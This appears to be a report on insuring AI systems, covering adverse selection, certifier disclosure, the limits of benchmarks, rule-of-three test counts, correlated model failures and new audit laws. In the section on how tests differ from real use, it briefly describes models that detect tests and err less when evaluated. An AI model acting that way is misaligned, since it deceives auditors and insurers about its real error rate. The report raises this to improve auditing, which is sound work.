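Akerlof used the same idea, in the form of adverse selection, to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65.

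The comparison with AI depends on companies knowing their own risk. Trout and colleagues think companies know far more about it than insurers do, and expect serious adverse selection by default. That seems right for a company that tests its systems and logs their failures. But many companies that bought a chatbot from a supplier probably don't know its error rate. If B doesn't know that it is B, it has less reason to leave the pool and less reason to pay for an audit that might show it to be A.

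Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge by an average, the rewards for good quality go mostly to the group. If A were one of 1,000 companies paying a common price and cut its error rate to B's, the group would save $93,750 in premiums and A's share would be about $94. A common price therefore weakens the incentive to make AI safer as well as to audit it.

Audits are one of several ways to reassure buyers about quality. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that do this. An AI supplier that promises to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, and can afford to, gives customers a reason to trust it without an auditor. Some of the missing demand for audits may have gone to such substitutes.

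### What certifiers choose to reveal

An audit lowers B's premium only if the insurer learns the result. In the simplest theory, competition pushes companies to publish their results through a process economists call unravelling. The company with the best result publishes it, insurers then expect worse results from those that haven't, the next-best company publishes to escape that suspicion, and so on until only the companies with the worst results stay silent.

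Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, review two reasons why unravelling can fail. If disclosure costs money, sellers with mediocre results don't disclose them. And if some sellers have never been tested, a buyer can't tell whether a seller who discloses nothing has a bad result or no result. Both reasons apply to AI audits, which are so rare that an insurer has little cause to suspect a company without one.

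The certifier's own interests also affect how much it reveals. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality passes a minimum standard, and can still capture much of the gain from trade.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, give an extreme case in which the certificate contains no information about quality. Buyers assume that an uncertified seller is the worst kind, so every other seller pays for a certificate to avoid that suspicion. Similarly, if business customers refused to buy uncertified chatbots, A and B would both pay for a certificate. A certifier that also published their error rates could make its certificate worth less to A and lose A's fee. The insurer, seeing two identical certificates, would still charge both companies $78,125.

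Certifiers may already have more detailed results than they publish. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential.

How the certifier charges also affects how much it reveals. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) finds that a profit-maximising certifier with a flat fee groups weaker and stronger sellers together so that all of them will pay. If the fee can vary with the grade, the certifier can reveal everything and earn the same profit. But a certifier that earns more for a better grade has a reason to inflate grades, which is why US reformers pushed for flat fees after the 2007–09 financial crisis. Requiring flat fees to prevent grade inflation can therefore make grades less informative.

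Lizzeri's model assumes that sellers know their own quality, while Celik and Strausz study sellers who know only part of it, which is closer to the position of most AI companies. Their monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller already knows but supplies too little new test data. If it offered weak sellers more informative tests, strong sellers would be tempted to choose the same cheap contract, and the certifier would have to offer them a better deal to keep them from switching. If this result carries over to AI, a dominant certifier would supply too little new test data, such as error rates.

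A vaguer certificate can leave the market better informed overall if more sellers buy it. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a precise certificate commands a high fee and only some sellers buy it, while a coarser one can attract them all. They cite the US Energy Star label, which has only a few grades and covers 96% of the dishwasher market. Credit ratings have about twenty steps, and only about half of US municipal bonds carry one. Dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways, so this is more an illustration than a test. Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) finds that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve quality, though less than full information would.

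Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Companies that sell or deploy AI products can already choose among many auditors, so competition might encourage disclosure in AI auditing too. But insurers would need to compare what different auditors disclose, which is difficult without a common scale.

### Who pays for a common measure

Suppose one insurer invents a private method for telling A from B. Its rivals still cannot recognise B and quote $78,125, so the insurer can win B's business at $75,000 without offering the fair premium of $31,250. B saves $3,125, and the insurer keeps the rest of the difference between the fair premium and its rivals' quote.

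If several insurers can read the same audit result, they bid against one another and the price falls towards $31,250. The same audit could then save B fifteen times as much. So B needs the measure to be both accurate and used by rival insurers.

An audit is worth more when customers and investors also accept its result. Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence can all use standardised information about AI risk. Suppose an audit costs $30,000 and saves only $4,700 in premiums. It pays for itself if it also replaces the checks that ten business customers each require, at $3,000 per customer.

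Wider use also makes the measure more accurate. An insurer with ten customers like B expects about ten claims a year, and chance could easily move that number by a third. With 1,000 such customers, chance would typically move the total by only about 3%, if claims are independent. If only 1 error in 500 becomes a claim, the insurer with ten customers sees about one claim a year and learns very little from it.

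Despite these advantages, an insurer may not want to pay for a common measure alone. Suppose the measure costs $5 million to build and is worth $1 million to each of ten insurers. Together they would gain $5 million, but an insurer that built it alone would lose $4 million. Each would rather let the others pay. This is the usual problem with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Whoever builds the measure can reduce this problem by charging a subscription, as the publishers of some fire-rating schedules do.

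Competition makes the problem worse, because an insurer that shared a good private method would give up its profit on B. Trout and colleagues say that new kinds of insurance typically reward insurers for keeping data private, and that insurers don't always use the antitrust exemptions that let them pool loss records, as the history of cyber insurance shows. They expect AI to be different because the data go out of date within months, so hoarding them brings less advantage. That is plausible, but if the data go out of date that quickly, somebody has to keep paying to update the measure.

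Proeve adds two legal obstacles. Companies fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. An insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's system and does nothing about it may be liable, so it may prefer not to look. Proeve proposes an independent body between insurers and their customers that turns technical evidence into something an underwriter can price. Such a body would solve several of these problems. But if every insurer relied on it, it would be in much the same position as Lizzeri's monopoly certifier and might earn more by revealing less than insurers need.

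## What current tests and certificates say about expected loss

The price of covering system A depends on how often it makes costly errors, how many of those errors lead to claims, and how much a claim costs. Companies and researchers already produce plenty of evidence about AI systems, but most of it includes none of these numbers.

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Frequency of losses | Cost of a loss |
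|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks | Percentage correct | No | No |
| Performance evaluation | Tasks like those the system does at work | Error rate | In part | No |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attacks | Weaknesses, and the share of attacks that succeed | Only with a count of real attacks | A rough upper end |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and interviews | Certificate | No | No |
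| AIUC-1 | A company's safeguards and tests of its AI agent | Certificate | No | No |
| AI Assurance Level | The auditor's access and methods | Level from 1 to 4 | No | No |
| Safety grade for a developer | Published documents and company answers | Letter grade | No | No |
| Probabilistic risk model | Test scores, past losses and expert estimates | A range of possible losses | Estimated | Estimated |

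### Tests

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. In June 2026, Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, criticised the use of benchmarks in underwriting, arguing that they are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Leading models also score close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. If every applicant's chatbot runs on a model that scores 98%, the score cannot help an insurer tell good risks from bad ones.

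A performance evaluation comes closer to what an insurer needs. For the bank's chatbot, it might consist of 100,000 questions about accounts and fees and produce an error rate. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use such scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of the claims records they don't yet have. Somebody would still have to check the scores against claims.

Munich Re already bases the price of its aiSure policies on the model's error rate, after experts examine the system, according to the Geneva Association's full report on generative AI. This is easier than pricing liability. For the mortgage-screening tool, Munich Re has to estimate how likely accuracy is to fall below the agreed level and by how much. It doesn't have to estimate how many applicants would sue or what a court would award them, as an insurer covering the bank's liability does.

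If red teamers get 20 of 1,000 attacks past a bank chatbot's defences, the attack success rate is 2%. The expected number of successes per year also depends on how many attacks the bank will face, which the testers can't know. With 50 equally skilled attacks a year, the bank should expect one success, and with 5,000 it should expect a hundred. The testers can show whether a successful attacker only gets a rude reply or can steal a customer's savings, which gives the insurer some idea of how bad a loss could be.

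### Certificates and grades

An auditor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate checks, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks and carried out internal audits. Well-managed companies may have fewer accidents, and an insurer with enough certified and uncertified customers could find out by comparing them. In the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine describes ISO 42001 and similar indicators as still evolving and says there is no established certification for AI itself.

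AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's insurance, examines the product more directly. It combines checks on a company's safeguards with technical tests of its AI agent, and the company has to repeat those tests while the certificate is in force. The tests could produce error rates, but a customer who sees only the certificate doesn't learn them. AIUC has an unusual advantage because it can eventually compare certified companies' test results with their insurance claims. If it keeps those comparisons private, they will help it set its own prices but won't give anyone else a common measure.

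Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which an insurer could use to decide how far to trust an error rate. They want frontier developers in general to start at level 1, and those with the most advanced models to aim soon for level 2, where the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. The insurer might accept a reported rate of 1 in 40,000 after a level 2 audit and double it after a level 1 audit. It can make this adjustment only if it has an error rate to start with.

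Some organisations grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts gives each developer a letter grade based on matters such as its safety policies and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received the top grade, a C+. These grades may help a customer choose between developers. But a hospital and a toy shop that both use a C+ developer's model face very different losses, and nobody has a record of losses at each grade.

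### Risk models with numbers

A probabilistic risk model is the only kind of evidence in the table that can produce an expected loss directly. It breaks a harmful event into steps and estimates the chance or size of each one.

In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models use benchmark scores and expert judgment to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then combines the estimates.

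As a simplified example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If a panel of experts believes a new AI model will double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 6%, the expected loss becomes $24 million. If a different panel agrees about the attempts but puts the success rate at 10%, the expected loss becomes $40 million.

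The risk model's estimate is in dollars, which an insurer can use, but it is no more reliable than the experts' guesses behind it. The model shows which guess affects the estimate most, and so where more evidence would help. These models concern damage that criminals do with AI, so an insurer covering a customer-service chatbot would need a different one.

The Geneva Association considers simulation promising while loss data are scarce, and says regulators encourage it. Simulation does seem promising, as long as insurers don't assume a simulation is calibrated because it is detailed.

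### How tests differ from real use

Benchmarks usually test a model, but companies insure whole systems, which also include instructions, documents, tools and safeguards. The same model can lead to very different insurance claims in different systems, as with the brokerage's agent and the law firm's.

Gallagher Re says a benchmark measures performance rather than behaviour. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, says insurers care about how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). A model with an excellent score can still misread an instruction or give two customers different answers to the same question. Customers can type an effectively infinite range of things, so no fixed list of tests can cover them all.

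Contamination is another problem. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises the scores without making the models more reliable.

Advanced models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use. If a model makes fewer errors when it detects a test, the auditor will underestimate its error rate in real use. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behaviour into its diesel cars, whose software turned up the pollution controls when it detected an emissions test. More tests of the same kind would not correct the error, because the model could detect those too. Checking a random sample of real conversations would be more informative.

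An accurate audit result may not stay accurate for the whole policy year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose system B, which errs once in 40,000 conversations, passes an audit in January. In April its supplier updates the model, and B becomes as error-prone as A. The insurer charged $31,250 to cover B for the year, expecting one claim and $20,000 in losses. It should now expect 3.25 claims and $65,000 in losses.

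The risk can change even if the system doesn't. A chatbot that resisted every known attack in January may be vulnerable to one invented in June. In the Gallagher Re report's data, the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would protect insurers but raise the cost of staying audited. If an audit costs $30,000 and B needs a new one after each of three major updates a year, it would spend $90,000 a year to save at most $46,875. Automated tests after each update, with a full audit once a year, would probably be cheaper.

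Some models are also hard for outsiders to test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software weaknesses. Pocock asks how insurers can assess such models when independent evaluators can't use them, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Mythos and published its findings. Insurers can charge extra for uncertainty, as they did with early satellites, so Pocock goes too far when he concludes, as Mixides reports, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Pocock himself expects insurers to charge extra, and warns that this will raise costs for everyone.

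Restricted access probably matters less for the price of insuring an ordinary chatbot, because few ordinary companies can use a restricted model. It matters more for cyber insurance, because a company can be attacked by someone else's AI. Even there, the restriction may not matter for long, because the institute found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same cyber tests.

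Gallagher Re sees some progress. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has an index that penalises confident wrong answers, and the research group Epoch AI combines its own tests with other people's to reduce contamination. These improve the testing of models, but an insurer would still need to test the customer's system.

### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a chatbot makes no errors at all in testing. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may not have run enough tests to find an error. If the true rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this at 5% gives the usual upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

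$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. HumanEval has 164 problems, so even a perfect score would show only that a model fails on fewer than about 1 in 55 problems of that kind. A thousand tests without a failure would show a rate below about 1 in 333. Showing that a chatbot errs less than once in 40,000 conversations would take about 120,000 tests without a failure.

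System B would probably fail such an audit. Its error rate is exactly one in 40,000 conversations, so it would make three errors on average in 120,000 tests and have only a 5% chance of making none. To be likely to pass, a system needs an error rate well below the one it has to prove. A system that errs once in 400,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of making no errors in the same audit.

Telling A from B is easier than proving that B meets a strict limit. In 100,000 tests, A makes 10 errors on average and B makes 2.5. If the auditor treats any system with five or fewer errors as a B, it will misclassify A about 7% of the time and B about 4% of the time. An insurer could probably live with that. (Finding the rate of claims by testing would be far harder. B causes one claim per 2 million conversations, so it would take about 6 million clean tests to show that the rate is no higher.)

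The cost depends mostly on whether software or a person checks the answers. If software can run and check a conversation for 5 cents, 120,000 conversations cost $6,000. If a person must read each one for $1, the total is $120,000, well over twice what B could save in premiums. Gallagher Re notes that Artificial Analysis spent just under $5,000 to run its main set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and that set wasn't designed to find errors this rare.

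The tests also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 scenarios and has software reword each one 120 times, making 120,000 conversations. If the chatbot tends to pass or fail all versions of a scenario together, the auditor learns little more than from 1,000 tests, and the upper limit is close to 1 in 333.

An auditor can use fewer tests by concentrating on the conversations where errors are most likely. If nearly all of B's errors happen when customers argue about refunds, and 1 conversation in 100 is about refunds, an overall error rate of 1 in 40,000 corresponds to 1 in 400 among refund conversations. Showing that takes only 1,200 clean tests. This works only if the auditor knows how common refund conversations are and is right that errors elsewhere are negligible.

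The other source of evidence is real use. B handles 2 million conversations a year, or 120,000 in about 22 days. A company that can detect errors in its own logs could collect more evidence from real customers in a month than most audits collect, and could repeat the count after each update. The insurer would have to trust that count, so an outside auditor could usefully check it.

### Missing loss records

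No published study seems to track AI systems from their test scores to the incidents or insurance claims they later cause. Joerg Proeve has similarly remarked that nobody has publicly demonstrated the chain from an AI signal to a priced portfolio. The lack of such a study is the most important gap in the evidence, because no one knows whether a system with half the tested error rate has half the claims.

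Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. In a year, ten systems like A would produce about 40 claims and ten like B about 10, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If only 1 error in 500 led to a claim, the totals would be about 4 and 1, and the study would need roughly a hundred systems of each kind. AIUC and Armilla test systems before insuring them, so they could have enough data within a few years if they sign up enough customers.

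Public incident records are a poor substitute. The Stanford AI Index reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% on the year before, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in the same year. If both figures are right, incidents per dollar spent fell by more than 60%. But this doesn't show that AI became safer, because spending is a poor measure of use, many incidents have nothing to do with business customers, and reporting may have changed. Trout and colleagues have built an index of incidents relative to use, and discuss biases in both the incident and use figures.

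Most failures probably never reach a public record. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses that use generative AI, 34.7% had experienced or heard of inaccurate or misleading output at their own organisation. That is about 208 businesses in one small sample, compared with 362 incidents recorded from all sources in a year. Many of those failures will have cost nothing, but neither the survey nor the incident count shows how many.

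Part of the difficulty, according to Asaka, is that AI mostly operates inside a company, where outsiders can't see it, while they can often assess cyber risk from public data. Public information on incidents may be scarcer still outside Western countries. Reinsurance News reports that the Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, also finds very little data on losses but expects this to improve. More years of data will help only if the older systems resemble the ones insurers are covering. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which means an eightfold increase over a one-year policy.

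### Nine criteria of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for judging whether private insurance can cover a risk, published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) summarise how the Geneva Association applied it to generative AI, and name maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the main problems.

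| Criterion | The Geneva Association's concern | Standout problem |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| Average loss | Misinformation or fines could make incidents expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Data are limited, though losses should be frequent enough in the medium term | |
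| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check customers' risks and how they manage them | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Extra charges for uncertainty may be too much for small businesses | |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | |
| Consistency with public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | |

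CSIS reports these results inconsistently. Its key judgments list loss frequency as a failed criterion instead of average loss, while its later discussion correctly lists the same three failed criteria as Jia and colleagues. CSIS also says in one place that the other six criteria are all at risk, and in another that five are under strain and one is fine.

The ratings deserve less weight than their checklist format suggests. The Geneva Association calls them inherently subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. CSIS describes the assessment as drawing on the survey of 600 businesses, but the survey covered how customers use generative AI, what worries them and what insurance they want. It did not measure losses, so it provides little support for the ratings.

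The survey is more useful on demand for insurance, though the Geneva Association chose only respondents who used generative AI and had a say in buying insurance. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover, a result the Geneva Association itself finds surprisingly high. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, which is consistent with adverse selection. More than 60% of medium-sized and large companies believed their existing policies already covered generative AI.

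The rating for average loss is the least convincing of the three. CSIS argues that a single kind of failure, in which AI confidently produces false content, caused losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. But Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, involved criminals who used a deepfake of the firm's executives. CSIS also includes a $110 million defamation claim against Google, which may not end up paying that amount. An insurer would price these as different risks, just as it prices house fires and burglaries separately. Losses from just one of these risks, such as chatbots misquoting refund policies, may well vary much less.

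The Geneva Association finds that older, narrower AI systems, such as those that classify data or make predictions, are fairly insurable. Their tasks are well defined, so errors are easier to count. Restricting a chatbot to a few tasks may make it easier to insure as well as safer.

An audit could help most with information asymmetry, because it lets the insurer check what the customer already knows. It could help much less with the maximum possible loss, which depends on how many other companies would suffer from the same fault.

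### Accumulation through shared models

In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published a study of how AI failures could spread between companies. Its main finding is that AI systems can seem independent and still share weaknesses (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). The study distinguishes concentration from correlation (Cueto, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, 2026).

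Concentration means many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. If a faulty update makes a popular model quote the wrong prices, every shop that uses it may have to honour them. The study's example, though not an AI failure, is the 2024 IT outage, in which one supplier's faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices.

Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. Suppose two banks buy lending tools that rival suppliers trained on similar credit records. Both tools might wrongly reject the same kind of applicant, and both banks might face lawsuits, even though neither supplier had an outage. Using several suppliers protects a company if one of them fails, but not necessarily if their systems share a weakness, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten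 business resilience* (2026).

The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is therefore better evidence of a large insurer's concerns than of the size of the risk.

An example shows why the difference matters. The earlier insurer's 1,000 customers share one model, which has a 1-in-40 chance of a fault that adds $800 million in claims. A second insurer also covers 1,000 companies, but they are spread evenly over ten models, each with an independent 1-in-40 chance of such a fault.

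Both insurers expect to lose an average of $20 million a year to such faults. The first has about a 1-in-40 chance of losing $800 million in a given year. The second has about a 22% chance of at least one fault in a given year, but it usually loses only $80 million when that happens. Its chance of two or more faults, which would cost it at least $160 million, is also about 1 in 40.

The second insurer's advantage depends on the ten models failing independently. If all ten share a weakness, that insurer could also lose $800 million in a year, and it could not have seen the risk by counting suppliers. Gallagher Re suspects that narrow tests make a shared weakness more likely, because developers who all aim for the same benchmarks may end up with similar models.

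Gallagher Re says current evaluations don't measure whether failures would strike many insured companies at once. Researchers could measure some of this correlation by giving several models the same questions and counting how often they fail together. If two models each get 1% of answers wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 question in 10,000. If both are wrong on 1 in 200, they fail together fifty times as often as they would by chance.

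Zurich and St. Gallen sort AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first contains limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains risks with identifiable causes that could affect many companies at once. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and for which liability is unclear. The fourth contains systemic risks whose causes and scale can hardly be known in advance. An audit that measures one company's error rate is most useful in the first zone.

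*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* treats dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem AI poses for insurers. Liability for AI mistakes resembles older kinds of liability, and intentional wrongdoing is an old problem too. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude accumulation risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a model provider's failure. This would protect insurers but leave many of their customers without cover when a popular model failed.

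Accumulation also makes it harder for insurers to arrive at a common price, even when they measure risk the same way. Suppose two insurers read the same audit and agree that a company's expected loss is $20,000. One already covers hundreds of other companies that use the same model, and the other covers almost none. The first will want to charge more because a single fault could bring claims from all of them, and no audit of the new customer can change that exposure.

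## Other causes of weak demand for audits

Even if every insurer could use audit findings to set premiums, a company might have good reasons to skip an audit. The law may not require one, and someone else may pay when the system fails. Such causes could explain weak demand instead of the missing risk measure, though some also make risk harder to measure or make measuring it less useful.

### No legal duty

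In most places a company can sell an AI system without an outside audit, so it weighs an audit against other uses of the money. If a law required audits, companies would buy them even if no insurer offered a discount.

People who work in assurance tend to favour this explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to practitioners for a report in July 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, they thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and, in particular, liability. One interviewee, who worked on certifying audits, thought the most straightforward way to build the profession was to make audits compulsory. (It would also be good for business.)

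The institute doubted that this would happen. It expected the political turn against regulation to mean that legal "compliance will likely be removed as a motivator", so it looked for commercial motives instead, such as avoiding an embarrassing failure or reassuring investors. That forecast now looks wrong for frontier developers, since Illinois passed an audit law a year later, but it still looks about right for the much larger number of companies that only use AI.

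### Who pays when AI fails

A company has less reason to look for faults if other people bear most of the resulting losses. Contracts often shift losses in this way. OpenAI, for example, caps what it owes a customer at a year's fees.

Suppose a supplier sells an AI tool to 1,000 clinics for $30,000 a year each. Each clinic has a 1% chance a year of a faulty answer that leads to a $2 million claim, so the total expected loss is $20 million a year. An audit would find the fault, and fixing it would halve the risk and save $10 million a year. But if the contracts limit the supplier's share of each claim to $30,000, the supplier saves only $150,000. If the audit and the repair cost $500,000, the supplier is better off without them.

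The clinics would pay for this audit if they knew what it would find. An extra $1,000 from each would raise $1 million, twice what the supplier needs. But no clinic knows about the fault in advance, and one clinic asking for an audit has little influence over a supplier with 999 other customers. Some clinics may also expect an older insurance policy to cover the loss.

A contract binds only the people who sign it, so an injured patient may still be able to sue the supplier directly. This will become easier in Europe under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and suppliers cannot use a contract to avoid liability under it. It covers harm to individuals but not the business losses of a company whose AI agent deletes its records.

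Where the law is unclear, the supplier and the customer can each hope that the other will pay for any harm. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that large premium discounts would give companies a clear reason to support audits, but that liability law must first assign responsibility for the harm. This seems right, because an insurer's price reflects only the losses its customer would bear. If the supplier of the clinics' tool bought liability insurance, a perfect risk measure would show the insurer that the audit had halved the risk, but the expected claims would still fall by only $150,000.

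Liability therefore explains some of the weak demand attributed to the missing measure, and it also limits how much a better measure could achieve.

### Few customers and limited access

Six companies signed this year's White House accord on AI safety. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers has few potential customers beyond them, so it loses a large part of its market if it upsets one of them.

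Other industries with few companies and dangerous products often don't leave audits to a private market. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and telecommunications. They scored each on factors such as how uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how concentrated the industry is. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and fairly harmless, private auditors do the work under public supervision.

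Nine cases can show only a rough association, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits worked. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of advanced models, and that private firms handle most audits of governance and security. If they are right, part of the frontier audit market is thin because a market is the wrong institution for the most sensitive tests, and that thinness need not be a concern.

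Restricted access makes an audit less informative and therefore less valuable. An auditor with an ordinary user's access can count a model's mistakes but cannot examine the reasoning behind them or test a version without safeguards. For a frontier developer, though, restricted access is partly a result of weak demand, because a developer that badly wanted a convincing audit could give the auditor more access.

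A company that builds on somebody else's model may want a thorough audit but be unable to buy one at any price, because it can't give the auditor access to the model's internals. A hospital, for example, can share its records and settings, but it can't open up the model inside a product it bought.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Stein and colleagues, like Weil, expect auditors to be lenient when the company under audit chooses them, because the auditors want to be chosen again. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may own shares in an AI company because they used to work there, or may hope to work there next. They give the example of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees.

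The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. Some kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In this second group, false reports that a factory met the emissions standard fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

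Gujarat already had a common measure, since every auditor reported the same pollutants in the same units. The old reports were still unreliable, but factories kept buying them because the law required audits. Leniency doesn't necessarily reduce demand when the buyer only needs a report to comply with the law, but it does when the buyer wants to convince somebody else, as with most voluntary AI audits. An insurer or customer who expects leniency will ignore a good result.

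Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar central fund for AI, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year by their estimate. Six contributors would provide $60 million to $300 million a year. The fund would bring more money into the market, make auditors more independent and give them a steady income. But it would also replace six customers with one, so it would not make the market thicker.

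### Reasons not to look

Joerg Proeve thinks insurers may also prefer not to audit AI systems because an audit can find problems they would rather not know about. For example, an insurer might test a hospital's chatbot in March, find that it sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug, and renew the policy anyway. If the chatbot harms a patient in June, the patient's lawyer will want to see the March test as evidence that the insurer knew about the errors.

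This is probably the weakest of the rival explanations. Proeve describes a worry but no court case, and Munich Re, AIUC and Armilla are willing to examine the AI systems they insure. An insurer that finds a flaw can also protect itself by making cover conditional on its repair.

The fear is more plausible for the company being audited. A company that never tested for wrong doses can at least say in court that it didn't know, which puts it in a much better position than one that received an audit report and did nothing. Careful companies can address this by fixing what the auditor finds, so the fear mainly deters those that expect the audit to find more than they can afford to fix.

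### The duties now arriving

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding.

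On December 3 the White House announced deadlines. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It is unclear whether the auditors will do that or the smaller job of checking whether a company's controls work.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists January 31, 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards for the controls, so a company could hire its auditor a month before settling what the auditor should check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing any of the existing deadlines.

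*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so both writers have a commercial interest in rules that favour established auditors, but the danger of careless auditors undercutting careful ones is real. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, a superficial one costs $200,000 and either will satisfy the accord, the thorough auditor can sell only to customers who want more than compliance.

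Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

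The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Under the act's text, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and public reports but not the separate section on reporting incidents to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the whole act.

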